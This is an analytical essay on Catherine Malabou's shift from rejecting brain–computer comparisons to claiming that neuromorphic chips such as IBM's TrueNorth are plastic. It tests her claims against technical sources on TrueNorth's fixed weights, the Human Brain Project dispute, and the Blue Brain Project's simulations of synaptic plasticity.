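# Catherine Malabou on the Blue Brain Project and neuromorphic chips

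## Malabou's first view: plasticity separates brains from computers

Catherine Malabou is a French philosopher whose central concept is plasticity. She took it from Hegel, whom she credits with first making the word into a concept, and applied it to neuroscience, where the word means the brain's capacity to change. In *What Should We Do with Our Brain?* (2008; French original 2004), she argued that plasticity made the old comparison between brains and computers obsolete. She withdrew that claim in *Morphing Intelligence* (2019; French original 2017). An IBM chip with circuits modelled on neurons and their connections changed her mind. Engineers call such chips neuromorphic; Malabou calls them "synaptic". She also had in mind the Blue Brain Project, an attempt in Lausanne, Switzerland, to build a synthetic brain by simulation.

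### Synapses and how they change

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through extensions called dendrites and sends them out through another extension, the axon. The point where one neuron's axon meets the next neuron is a synapse. At most synapses, chemicals called neurotransmitters carry signals across a tiny gap. Some synapses pass signals on more strongly than others, and a synapse's strength can change. Synaptic plasticity is change in that strength that depends on the neurons' activity.

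Malabou traces the idea of plasticity to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who supposed that synapses change their efficacy during perception and learning, so that circuits organise themselves through use. Neuroscientists call a lasting increase in efficacy long-term potentiation and a lasting decrease long-term depression. Her simplest example is the aplysia, a sea slug that pulls in its gills and siphon when touched. If harmless touching continues, the slug withdraws less and less, and less neurotransmitter crosses the synapses behind the reflex. Similarly, someone learning the piano gets the right movements partly because the connections behind the wrong ones weaken.

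Much of this comes from the French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who also wrote the book's foreword. On his account, a synapse grows and transmits better when it is used often, and transmits less well when it is idle. Two people's brains therefore differ, although they share the same general plan.

Malabou also finds plasticity in the brain's development and repair. A newborn's brain weighs about 300 grams, a fifth of the adult weight, and keeps developing for about fifteen years. During that time many neurons die and many connections disappear, a process she compares to the work of a sculptor's chisel. Her example of repair, taken from Jeannerod, is a stroke that damages the motor region on the right side of the brain and paralyses the left arm. Some movement later returns, and scans show activity in the undamaged left side of the brain when the patient tries to move the arm. She acknowledges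 that some damage is irreversible.

### Plasticity and flexibility

Malabou's philosophical concept of plasticity is broader than the neuroscientific one. The word comes from the Greek *plassein*, to mould. Clay is plastic because it takes a shape, and the plastic arts and plastic surgery give shape to things. In French, *plastique* is also an explosive. Malabou therefore uses plasticity to mean the capacity to receive, give and destroy form. She also draws on mechanics, where a plastic material, unlike an elastic one, does not spring back after being deformed. A finished marble statue, for example, cannot become the original block again. So a plastic thing keeps the marks of what happens to it, which limits what it can become next.

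Receiving and giving form fit the brain easily enough, because experience alters the synapses, and the altered circuits then shape what a person does and learns. The explosive sense of plasticity, the destruction of form, is harder to find in the brain. The death of neurons in development is one candidate, but Malabou wants something stronger, a rupture by which mental life breaks away from its neuronal basis. She proposes a further kind of plasticity for this, which she admits no neuroscientist has yet envisaged. In *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, a review essay with the same title as the book, Daniel W. Smith observes that her account of neuroscience and her analysis of the word "plasticity" run in parallel, and doubts that they always connect. His doubt seems justified for the explosive sense, but her case against the computer does not need that sense.

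In her 2004 book, Malabou defines flexibility as the capacity to receive form without giving it. "Flexibility is plasticity minus its genius," she writes, and she thinks people, including scientists, constantly mistake one for the other.

Her concern is political. She draws on *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, in which Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello studied the management literature of the 1990s and found it full of references to networks, mobile workers and bosses who no longer give orders. Some of it recommended "flexible, neural" teams. Malabou noticed the same vocabulary in descriptions of the brain, which emphasized performance, adaptation and the number of connections. If the brain is by nature ready to adjust to anything, then a labour market that demands endless adjustment begins to look natural too. She also found that writers described depressed people and Alzheimer's patients as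 cut off from the network, much as others described the long-term unemployed.

Smith admires this part of the book but points out that Malabou never explains how neuronal and social functioning determine each other, as she holds they do. She doesn't say whether a changed economy altered the way scientists saw the brain, or a new picture of the brain lent itself to the economy. She can criticize the shared vocabulary without settling this question, but she would have to settle it to claim that one caused the other.

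### The case against the computer

Malabou criticized two comparisons of the brain to a machine. The philosopher Henri Bergson had compared it to a telephone exchange, which connects or delays calls but adds nothing to the messages. The other comparison was to a computer, and by her account it dominated from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s. It assumed that thinking is calculating and that calculating is running a program. On this view, the brain holds the program and sends out the orders.

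Against this she set three features of the plastic brain:

- It has no such place. Regions join in temporary networks to suit the task, and the same region can serve in several of them.
- The signals that pass through the connections alter them, so nothing corresponds to a fixed set of instructions.
- Signals have to cross gaps between neurons, and she thought that this let an element of chance into the result.

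She concluded that the comparison was "moot", and cited in support a section of a book by Jeannerod whose title declares it not pertinent.

Malabou's argument was narrower than this verdict. She allowed that mechanical models are to some extent indispensable for thinking about the brain, but she rejected the idea of a program that governs from a centre. She also discussed the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended the comparison between brains and computers in *Consciousness Explained*. Dennett argued that computers are plastic too, because their memory gives them an enormous capacity to change even though their wiring is fixed. Malabou was sympathetic and suggested that the popular picture of computers might be as outdated as the popular picture of brains, but she declined to say whether the kind of machine Dennett described existed.

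Malabou had plenty of evidence that experience changes the brain's connections, but she only assumed that computers are limited to carrying out fixed programs from a centre, and she had already partly conceded this point to Dennett. A machine whose connections changed with use was bound to be a problem for her position, and learning networks of artificial neurons were not new in 2004. The postscript to *Morphing Intelligence* itself describes one from 1982, the Hopfield model.

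### "Our" brain

Malabou thought that comparing the brain to a computer was a scientific mistake that also hid from people their own part in making their brains. She adapted a saying she attributes to Marx, that humans make their own history without knowing it, by replacing "history" with "brain". Because experience shapes the brain, it is partly our work, and we bear some responsibility for the result. If genes alone fixed it, there would be no point in asking what we should do with it. She insists that the "we" in her book's title means everyone, not only philosophers, scientists or politicians.

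Her answer mostly describes what people should refuse to do and offers few positive proposals. She says they should not copy the world as it is, and should stop being the obliging individuals that flexibility calls for. She also recommends occasional "explosions of rage", which she distinguishes from terrorism.

Jeannerod's friendly foreword contains an awkward objection. People in the Middle Ages had the same brain as people today, with the same capacity to learn and adapt. The organisation of society has changed since then, and Jeannerod thinks the brain has little influence over that. Malabou comes close to granting the point when she writes that "neuronal liberation has not liberated us". She replies that people have yet to become conscious of their plasticity, and that this consciousness could give them grounds to resist. This is more a hope than a demonstration, but it explains why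 the difference between a brain and a machine mattered so much to her, since nobody would be responsible for anything if the brain merely ran a program.

### The second book and epigenesis

Malabou returned to the subject in May 2015, in three Wellek Library Lectures at the University of California, Irvine. She reworked them into *Métamorphoses de l'intelligence*, which Presses Universitaires de France published in 2017. Its subtitle, *Que faire de leur cerveau bleu ?* ("What should we do with their blue brain?"), changes the "our" of the earlier title to "their". Columbia University Press published Carolyn Shread's English translation in 2019, with a new postscript on artificial intelligence dated April 2018.

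There, Malabou divides the history of intelligence into three "metamorphoses". In the first, genetic fate, psychologists and eugenicists treated intelligence as an inherited quantity that a test could measure, and biologists later searched for its gene. The second, epigenesis and synaptic simulation, covers both the discovery that experience shapes the brain and the building of machines that imitate such a brain. The third, the power of automatism, is a future age in which intelligence becomes automatic once and for all because no firm border separates nature from artifice.

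Epigenesis is development through interaction with the environment rather than by a fixed genetic plan. Malabou approaches it through the Human Genome Project, which in 2001 reported about 30,000 human genes, only some 13,000 more than in a fruit fly. The French neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux sees a paradox in this small difference, because the human brain is vastly more complex than a fly's. If each gene matched one function, the extra genes would be far too few to explain the added complexity, so something besides the genes has to contribute to it.

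Changeux's explanation goes back to a theory he published with Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin in 1973. The developing brain forms more synapses than it will keep. Spontaneous and sensory activity then stabilises some of them, and many of the redundant ones disappear. Genes set the limits of this process but do not specify each connection. The process is most intense before birth and in the first years of life, but experience goes on modifying synapses long afterwards. Changeux himself contrasts the brain with computers, saying that its connections form by trial, error and selection and are not laid down in advance like a printed circuit.

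Malabou places Changeux's theory beside molecular epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence unchanged. Her example is a gene for fur colour in mice. Mice with the same version of the gene may be brown or yellow, depending on whether a chemical mark switches it off, and brown mothers can pass the mark on to their young. Both ideas are called epigenetic and both conflict with strict genetic determinism, but they describe different mechanisms. Changeux's theory is about which synapses survive and does not depend on such chemical marks. When Malabou speaks of an "epigenetic" turn in computing, she needs Changeux's sense of the word, because a chip can have connections that change with use but has no genes.

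Up to this point the second book strengthens the first, because Changeux supplies a fuller account of how experience makes a brain. Malabou breaks with the first book over machines, and in the preface she asks readers to take the second as a critique of it. She writes that she long believed neuronal plasticity ruled out any comparison between the natural brain and machines, especially computers.

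The preface also places the question within a broader discussion of biological and symbolic life. Biological life is life as an organism, and symbolic life is life as meaning, which people shape and choose and which seems to escape biology. Malabou holds that the two are one life, though philosophers have usually kept them apart. She thinks they meet in the brain, which keeps the body's internal state steady and is also where concepts form. She now adds a third kind, the simulation of life, and asks whether it is a threatening, intrusive copy of the other two or the intermediary that lets them relate to each other. She does not argue for an answer in the preface, but her leaning is clear, since she writes that any attempt to protect "nature" by separating it from technology is a dead end.

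## IBM's TrueNorth chip and the claim that plasticity can be programmed

Malabou explains her change of mind in the second chapter of *Morphing Intelligence*. After presenting Changeux's account of how experience shapes the brain, she writes that she could stop there, because it seems to support what she argued in 2004. Instead she turns to recent artificial intelligence and calls her earlier conclusions "wrongheaded". She first suspected they were wrong when she read a news article about TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that IBM presented in August 2014.

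### From a news article to an "epigenetic revolution"

Tech Times published the article under the headline "IBM's Neuro-Synaptic Chip Mimics Human Brain". Malabou thinks "mimics" is the wrong verb. She writes that the chip "is a synapse" rather than an imitation of one, because it functions as a synapse.

Malabou contrasts TrueNorth with ordinary computers, which follow a design that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and keep memory separate from computation. TrueNorth brings the two together, and its cores, the small units that make up the chip, work independently and can stop when they are not in use. Malabou infers that the chip has a plastic form of intelligence and can modify the efficiency of its own cores. She thinks that such a machine can have an environment, as an organism does, and that artificial intelligence has therefore gone through an "epigenetic revolution"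 of its own. She concludes that her 2004 book was "miles from the truth".

A prediction and a film also pushed Malabou toward this view. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that machines will read and rewrite their own programs. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with an operating system that adapts to him. Malabou says that the film shocked her as much as the chip did, and that the difference between biological plasticity and technological flexibility, which was central to her 2004 book, did not exist. A forecast and a film are not evidence about existing machines, so her argument depends on the chip.

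Malabou writes that the computers "of tomorrow" will have processors that adapt and transform themselves, but two pages later she writes that adaptable, transformable and autonomous processors "already exist". She also quotes Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team: "We envision augmenting our neurosynaptic cores with synaptic plasticity". Modha is describing plasticity as a future addition, which implies that the chip did not yet have it. The same sentence appears in his announcement of the chip, *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), where he also writes that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here".

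### How TrueNorth works

IBM developed TrueNorth under SyNAPSE, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had put about $53 million into the project since 2008, according to eWeek's *IBM Unveils SyNAPSE Chip That Mimics the Human Brain*. Malabou dates the chip to 2013, but in August of that year MIT Technology Review (2013) was still reporting on simulations of the design.

A major aim was to save energy. Modha describes a simulation with 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. It filled 96 racks of a supercomputer and still ran 1,500 times slower than real time. Modha estimates that a computer running it in real time would need 12 gigawatts, compared with the 20 watts a brain needs.

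In an ordinary computer, the processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory. Moving the data takes time and power, as the engineer Fabrizio Ottati explains in *TrueNorth*. IBM's designers therefore divided the memory among the chip's cores. Merolla, Arthur, Alvarez-Icaza and their colleagues described the chip in *Science* in 2014. It has 4,096 cores, a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and it used 63 milliwatts while processing video at 30 frames per second.

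These numbers follow from the layout of a core, which has 256 input lines, 256 neurons, and a grid in which every line can connect to every neuron. That gives 65,536 possible connections per core, and the chip's 4,096 cores give the advertised total of 256 million (IBM counts in powers of two). Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, describe each of these "synapses" as a switch that is either on or off. Its strength, or weight, comes from a table. Each input line belongs to one of four types, and each neuron holds one number between −255 and 255 for each type. The connections into any one neuron can therefore have at most four different weights at once.

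Each neuron keeps a running total, its potential *V*, and updates it at every tick, normally a thousand times a second:

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + \sum_i x_i(t)\,w_i + L$$

Here *x* is 1 if an input has just sent a spike and 0 if it has not, *w* is the weight of that input, and *L* is the leak, a constant that, when negative, drains the potential. If the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its potential resets, for instance to 0. The spike travels to an input line on the same core or another one.

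Suppose a neuron following this rule has two inputs, each with a weight of 2, and both send a spike at every tick. The leak subtracts 1 per tick, the threshold is 6, and the potential resets to 0 after each firing. The neuron gains 3 per tick, so it fires every second tick forever. Now suppose each firing also adds 1 to both weights, a change the rule leaves out. After two firings the neuron gains 7 per tick, so it fires at every tick.

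| Tick | Potential, fixed weights | Potential, changing weights | Changing weights after the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | 6, fires | 6, fires | 3 and 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 and 3 |
| 4 | 6, fires | 10, fires | 4 and 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 7, fires | 5 and 5 |
| 6 | 6, fires | 9, fires | 6 and 6 |

Both neurons receive the same signals, but the one with changing weights responds differently at tick 5 than at tick 1 because of what happened to it in between. This is a very crude form of synaptic plasticity, and TrueNorth's equation contains nothing like it.

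### IBM's engineers set the connections beforehand

TrueNorth had no on-chip learning, meaning it did not change the strengths of its own connections while it ran. According to Indiveri and Liu's *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), its synapses have no mechanism for plasticity, so they cannot learn during use or form memories. The paper adds that synapses a network does not need still take up space on the chip, whereas a brain typically removes unused synapses. This difference bears on Malabou's talk of epigenesis because the removal of unused synapses is half of Changeux's theory.

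Esser and colleagues trained their networks off the TrueNorth chip, on graphics processors, which are conventional chips that do many calculations in parallel. They used backpropagation, a procedure that runs a batch of examples through a network, measures the error in its output, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. TrueNorth's synapses are too coarse for such small changes, so the team kept a precise hidden weight for every connection and rounded it to −1, 0 or 1. After training, software converted the weights into a configuration file for the chip.

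On eight collections of images and sounds, including traffic signs and fragments of speech, the networks came close to the best accuracy of the time. They processed between 1,200 and 2,600 frames a second and used at most 275 milliwatts. But the networks were trained on a conventional computer's graphics processors, where their connections changed with experience, and the brain-like chip ran a fixed copy of the result.

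This undermines Malabou's argument more than her conclusion. If plasticity means connections that change with use, then ordinary computers running learning software had it, at least during training, long before IBM made a neuromorphic chip. She comes close to this point in her 2018 postscript, where she describes deep learning as improvement through examples, without task-specific programming, but she does not notice that this removes the need for a special chip.

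TrueNorth can also be judged by the three features that she used to distinguish brains from computers in 2004. It has no centre that sends out orders, since memory and computation are spread over thousands of cores, and she reads it correctly on this point. It is harder to say whether the chip involves chance. The cores contain random number generators to model the irregular firing of real neurons, according to Portside's *IBM Researchers Make A Chip Full of Artificial Neurons*. But networks on the chip also match, spike for spike, the same networks in Compass, IBM's simulator for conventional hardware, so any randomness can be reproduced exactly. The chip clearly lacks the third feature, because its signals do not alter the connections they pass through.

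The match with Compass is also a problem for the claim that the chip "is a synapse". If a switch on TrueNorth counts as a synapse because of what it does, a simulated switch in Compass should too, because it does the same thing. Yet Compass runs on the kind of computer that Malabou says synaptic chips have left behind. The chip's advantage is that it uses less energy, by a factor of 176,000 in one comparison with a traditional processor. Synapses also change strength with use, which is why Malabou valued them, but TrueNorth's do not.

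Malabou describes TrueNorth as recognising objects with its own cores and memory, "just like a brain", rather than by following instructions or consulting a preloaded database. She is right about the instructions, because engineers program the chip by choosing connections and parameters. But those connections and parameters are preloaded, and everything the chip can recognise depends on them. In the terms of her 2004 book, the chip is flexible, because it can receive almost any form from its engineers but does not give form itself.

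Ekin Erkan raises none of this in a 2020 review of *Morphing Intelligence* for the journal *Chiasma*. Erkan repeats the claim that synaptic chips have their own plastic form of intelligence, and quotes with approval Malabou's prediction that machines will invent epigenetic manipulation of themselves. Erkan credits Malabou's change of mind partly to the historian David Bates, who wrote about machines that interrupt their own routines. Erkan also praises her for joining philosophy to empirical science, but the praise is weakened because neither of them checked whether the chip learns.

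### Chips that do change with use

An earlier IBM design fits Malabou's description, but she praises TrueNorth, a larger chip that doesn't. Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember* reported that IBM made two prototype cores in 2011, each with 256 neurons. One had 262,144 programmable synapses and the other had 65,536 "learning synapses". *Bridging the Semantic Gap*, a 2013 conference paper by Nere, Hashmi and colleagues, confirms that the second core could rewrite its connections while it ran. It offered four learning rules, including a Hebbian rule and one that depends on whether an input's spike comes just before or just after the neuron's own. Malabou mentions IBM's 2011 work only to say that the chip had a single core.

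Nere and colleagues also complicate the verdict on TrueNorth. They took the 2011 core that had no built-in learning and showed how to combine its simple neurons into groups that behave according to a learning rule. The core cannot rewrite its synapses, so the change must occur in the neurons' activity. One reason they gave for preferring this method was that circuits for learning at every synapse take up space and power, and many networks would leave much of that capacity unused. TrueNorth's neurons are very similar to that core's, so engineers could perhaps have built learning groups on it too. A chip without plastic synapses can still be part of a system that learns, but someone has to design the system that way, and the TrueNorth networks that Esser and colleagues describe were trained before they ran on the chip.

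There were other candidates in Europe, including BrainScaleS, which Indiveri and Liu describe as a system with 200,000 neuron circuits and 50 million plastic synapses on one silicon wafer. Its circuits run between a thousand and ten thousand times faster than biological ones, so researchers can study slow changes in a network quickly. By 2015 it belonged to the Human Brain Project, the large European programme that Malabou discusses a few pages after TrueNorth. Intel's later Loihi chip has built-in circuits that update the weights during use. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) uses Loihi as an example of on-chip learning and TrueNorth as an example of the opposite approach.

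In her postscript, Malabou adds the example of memristors, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst were developing for neuromorphic computing. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages and currents previously applied to it. It suits her argument much better than TrueNorth, because the device itself keeps a trace of its past and can store and process information in the same place. She takes memristors as a sign that the epigenetic revolution is "clearly underway". In 2025, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* still described their reliability as a bottleneck.

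Malabou also changes her claim of identity in the postscript. She now argues that the more closely artificial brains imitate biological ones, the more they differ from them, because algorithms calculate at speeds no brain can match. She doesn't try to reconcile this with "It is a synapse", which would be difficult.

IBM did not go straight from TrueNorth to the plastic successor Modha had envisaged. Open Neuromorphic's page on TrueNorth lists the chip as end-of-life. A more recent publication by Modha's group presents a system built from NorthPole, another brain-inspired IBM chip, for inference with large language models, which means running them after training. This work is again mainly about using learned connections efficiently. Some chips do learn while they run, which refutes the claim that no machine can have plastic connections but does not show that computing as a whole has gone through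 an epigenetic revolution.

### Is programmed plasticity still plasticity?

After concluding that plasticity can be programmed, Malabou asks, "But is a programmable and programmed plasticity still plasticity?" She replies that plasticity and programs are not opposites in principle, since genes program the epigenetic mechanisms of living things. She describes biological plasticity as "programmed not to be programmed". She then asks what would be left of the brain's plasticity if a synaptic processor could simulate all its powers of improvisation and interpretation, but she does not answer.

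The phrase makes sense, though it sounds like a paradox, if one separates a rule for change from the changes themselves. In Changeux's theory, genes set the limits and activity determines which synapses survive. A learning chip works in a similar way. In the made-up example, the designer decides that each firing will add 1 to the weights, but the weights reach 4 only because certain signals arrived. Without any input signals, they would still be 2. So if a genetic program does not stop a brain from being plastic, a rule written by an engineer should not stop a chip from being plastic either. IBM's 2011 learning core is plastic in this sense, but TrueNorth is not, because its engineers fixed the weights as well as the rules.

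Malabou defines plasticity by a thing's capacity to receive, give and destroy form. Engineers write learning rules for a purpose, while nobody designed the genes, but that difference concerns where the rule came from, not what the chip can do. It is harder to say how much form a chip gives. A person who has learned the piano goes on to seek out new music, and so helps decide what will shape their brain next, whereas the neuron in the example only fires more often. Whether a learning chip does anything comparable depends on the system around it, especially on whether its output affects its later input.

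Brains also change in several ways at once. Indiveri and Liu list changes in synapses that last less than a second, others that last hours or weeks, a slower adjustment that keeps neurons from becoming too active or too quiet, and the physical growth and loss of connections. The rule in the example lacks the slower adjustment, so its weights would rise without limit. A processor that simulated the brain's plasticity "entirely" would need all these forms working together, and TrueNorth's synapses have none of them.

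Even if such a processor existed, the brain would be just as plastic, though it would no longer be the only plastic thing. Malabou could therefore have given up the contrast with computers and still held people responsible for what they make of their brains.

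## The Blue Brain Project: Malabou's account and what was simulated

Malabou's other example is the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to build a brain in software. The project gives her second chapter its title and the book its French subtitle, but she describes it in only about three pages (92 to 95 of the English edition). By her account, the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded it in Lausanne in 2005 to create a synthetic brain, and its name comes from Blue Gene, the IBM computer that ran the simulations. The project started with the neocortical column, a small cylinder of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. She says a column has 10,000 neurons in a rat and 60,000 in a human.

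Malabou reports a first artificial rat column in 2008, a circuit of 100 columns and a million cells in 2011, and a complete human brain of 100 billion cells due in 2023. She adds that Markram's supreme aim was to give this brain consciousness, but cites no source. The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* dates the rat column slightly earlier, with a simpler version in 2006 and an initial model finished in November 2007. It has no entry for a circuit of 100 columns and does not mention consciousness.

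At the end of the passage, Malabou compares brain mapping to the Human Genome Project and writes that the old obsession with an "intelligence gene" seems to have spread to neurons and cortical columns. This is unfair to Blue Brain. People who looked for an intelligence gene wanted to explain why some individuals are more intelligent than others, whereas Markram's team modelled typical rodent tissue and did not measure intelligence.

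### The Human Brain Project and the letter of 2014

Malabou treats Blue Brain together with the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. Markram led both, and his Blue Brain team coordinated the proposal for the European project. But Blue Brain ran from 2005 to 2024 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), with Swiss government funding, and worked mainly on rats and mice. The Human Brain Project had 113 partner organisations in 2014 and an estimated budget of €1.19 billion over ten years, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). Simulating a whole human brain was one of its key objectives, so the 2023 deadline in Malabou's account fits its schedule better than Blue Brain's.

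She also writes that nearly 800 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter on July 7, 2014, criticizing the cost, centralization and unconvincing results of Blue Brain. The letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), does not mention Blue Brain. It had 154 signatures when it reached the Commission and more than 750 by September.

The signatories objected that the Human Brain Project's approach had been too narrow from the start and was getting narrower. Its latest plan removed a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories. They also criticized the project's governance and lack of openness, and asked for a transparent review. If the review failed to meet their conditions, they wanted the money to go to neuroscience more broadly, preferably through grants to individual researchers. Otherwise they would refuse to apply for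 the "partnering projects" that were supposed to supply about half of the budget. Malabou is therefore right about the centralization and the excluded researchers, but she attributes them to the wrong project.

Her mistake is understandable, because some critics also connected the two projects. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, complained that the European project had come to look like a costly expansion of Blue Brain. Laurent had signed the letter, and both had originally joined the project. They accepted that simulation is essential to modern science, but argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. Neuroscientists still had no detailed map of the connections between neurons, and nobody had formulated the hypotheses. *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project*,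 in The Scientist, quoted Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, as saying it was "crazy" to think that neuroscientists already understood the brain well enough to choose what to simulate.

Markram replied that the opposition was premature and that the signatories were reluctant to accept a new way of doing neuroscience. Other supporters pointed out that biologists had once criticized the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project, unlike this one, had well-defined goals. They use the comparison better than Malabou does, and their point fits her own account of the genome, in which a complete list of genes did not explain the brain's complexity.

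The best scientific argument for simulation is that there are too many kinds of neurons, and far too many pairs of kinds, for experimenters ever to record each one in the laboratory. If a model can predict the missing measurements from the available ones, researchers can check a few of the predictions and skip the remaining measurements. In its main publication, Blue Brain tried to show that this works.

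### Building a piece of rat cortex

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled a block of cortex that handles sensation from the hind limb of a two-week-old rat. The 0.29-cubic-millimetre block contains about 31,000 neurons, three times as many as the column in Malabou's account. This part of the cortex has no visible columns, so the team chose a radius of 210 micrometres, the smallest at which the dendrites in the middle of the block were close to their maximum density. The "column" is thus partly a convention, although Malabou presents it as what neuroscientists consider the smallest functional unit of the neocortex.

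The team began with the shapes of cells. They recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. The stain was good enough for experts to classify 2,052 of the cells, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. This gave them 55 types of shape. Software restored the branches that slicing had cut off, and the team then produced more cells by slightly varying the angles and lengths of the branches.

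They also injected current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted them into 11 electrical types by firing pattern, such as steady or stuttering. Cells of the same shape can belong to different electrical types, and they counted 207 combinations of shape and electrical type.

Next, an algorithm placed the cells in the block, layer by layer, at the densities the team had counted in real tissue. The model had about 638 million places where a synapse could form because an axon passed close to another cell's dendrite. This was far too many, so the algorithm applied rules derived from real connections to cut them down to about 37 million synapses. The last cut, called "plasticity pruning", removes connections at random until the statistics match those of real tissue. The name recalls Changeux's theory that activity decides which synapses survive, but this pruning happens before any simulated neuron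 has fired.

To simulate the block, a supercomputer calculates how the voltage changes in every part of every cell. The model divides each neuron into small compartments, and the voltage *V* in a compartment follows an equation of the kind that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for nerve fibres:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - \sum_k g_k\,(V - E_k)$$

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current that arrives from synapses and neighbouring compartments. The sum is over the kinds of ion channel, which are pores that let charged particles through the membrane. For each kind, *g* is how easily current passes and *E* is the voltage at which the current stops. Because *g* depends on the voltage, a small rise in voltage can open channels that raise it further, producing a spike. The model has 13 kinds of channel. By comparison, a neuron on IBM's TrueNorth chip has a single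 potential and no shape.

The team inferred most of the connections. The 55 types of cell allow 3,025 possible pairings. The algorithm predicted that 1,941 of these occur, and for the vast majority of those nobody had measured the strength of the synapses. The team filled the gaps with averages from broader classes of connection. The simulated responses were too weak at first, so the team concluded that earlier experimenters had underestimated synaptic strength, and raised it about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones. They then checked ten types of connection not used in this correction and found a fair but imperfect correlation of 0.6 with laboratory measurements.

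The whole circuit behaved more realistically than one might expect from such patchy data. It produced slow bursts of activity that started in the fifth of the cortex's six layers and spread, and a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons produced bursts about once a second, as real slices do. Markram and colleagues write that their simulations reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". This must refer to the simulations of the whole circuit, since they had already fitted the cells and synapses to recordings. The block was also cut off from the rest of the brain, and only about 20 percent of the synapses on its neurons would come from other neurons inside it. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes later work with an enlarged version, in which researchers injected random noise into the cells to make up for the missing input.

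### Did the simulated synapses change?

The important question for Malabou is whether the simulated brain was plastic. The answer depends on the kind of plasticity she means, which she does not specify. Deperrois and Graupner (2020) explain in *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune sensitive range of synaptic plasticity* that short-term changes in a synapse fade within minutes, whereas long-term changes last from hours to a lifetime. Neuroscientists think the long-term changes are the basis of learning and memory. Brains also grow new connections and lose old ones.

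The 2015 model included short-term changes in synapses. It used the Tsodyks–Markram model, which Markram had helped develop years earlier and which treats a synapse as having a limited stock of resources. Suppose each spike releases half of what is left. If the stock starts full at 1, the first spike releases 0.5. If the second spike comes before the synapse has recovered at all, it releases half of the remaining 0.5, or 0.25. After a long rest the stock is full again, and the next spike again releases 0.5.

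These numbers are close to those in the simulation. For the most common excitatory synapses, Markram and colleagues set the released share at 0.5 and the time constant of recovery at 671 milliseconds. If *R* is the stock left after a spike, the stock after a further *t* milliseconds is

$$1-(1-R)\,e^{-t/671}$$

When a second spike arrives 100 milliseconds after the first, the stock is therefore about 0.57 and the synapse releases 0.28. Three seconds later, the synapse again releases almost exactly 0.5.

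This counts as synaptic plasticity in neuroscience. But by the distinction Malabou borrows from mechanics, the synapses in the 2015 simulation were elastic rather than plastic, because a few seconds of rest would erase the effects of earlier activity, however long the simulation had run.

At that point, the Blue Brain team was still planning to simulate long-term change in synapses. The US Department of Energy gave the team supercomputer time for this in 2016 and renewed the award for another year in December 2017, by which time Malabou's book had come out in French. The rule for long-term change appeared in 2022, in *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, where Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues added it to pairs of neurons taken from a circuit of 163,271 cells.

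Their rule depends on calcium, which flows into the receiving side of a synapse when the two neurons are active. A large amount strengthens the synapse and a moderate amount weakens it. In the equation, *ρ* (rho) is the synapse's efficacy, from 0 for fully weakened to 1 for fully strengthened, and *c* is the calcium signal accumulated over time:

$$\tau\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -\rho(1-\rho)(0.5-\rho) + \gamma_p(1-\rho)\,\Theta[c-\theta_p] - \gamma_d\,\rho\,\Theta[c-\theta_d]$$

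Each Θ is a switch that equals 1 when the calcium is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. The second term, which has the higher threshold, strengthens the synapse, and the third weakens it. The two *γ* (gamma) values set how strongly each acts, and *τ* (tau) sets the overall pace. The first term works even without calcium. It pushes an efficacy above 0.5 towards 1 and one below 0.5 towards 0, so if activity moves the efficacy across 0.5, it stays on the new side. Efficacy changes the share of resources that a spike releases. If a change in efficacy raised that share from 0.5 to 0.6, a fully rested synapse would release 0.6 of its resources at a spike until further activity changed the share again.

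Chindemi and colleagues fitted 11 parameters of their rule to five laboratory protocols on two types of connection, then tested it on others. The rule correctly predicted how strengthening increases at firing frequencies outside the fitted range. It did not reproduce one set of results from the visual cortex, where the simulated synapses strengthened too readily, or the results for a type of cell whose synapses change by a different mechanism. A single rule seems to cover many of the connections between pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the neocortex, but not every kind of synapse.

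In *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025) then applied the rule to a network of 211,712 neurons. They presented ten input patterns repeatedly, in random order, for ten minutes of simulated time. About 7 percent of the synapses changed, and more of them weakened than strengthened. Most of the change came in the first minute or two, and the network then stabilized. Afterwards it responded more reliably, and its responses to different patterns were more distinct.

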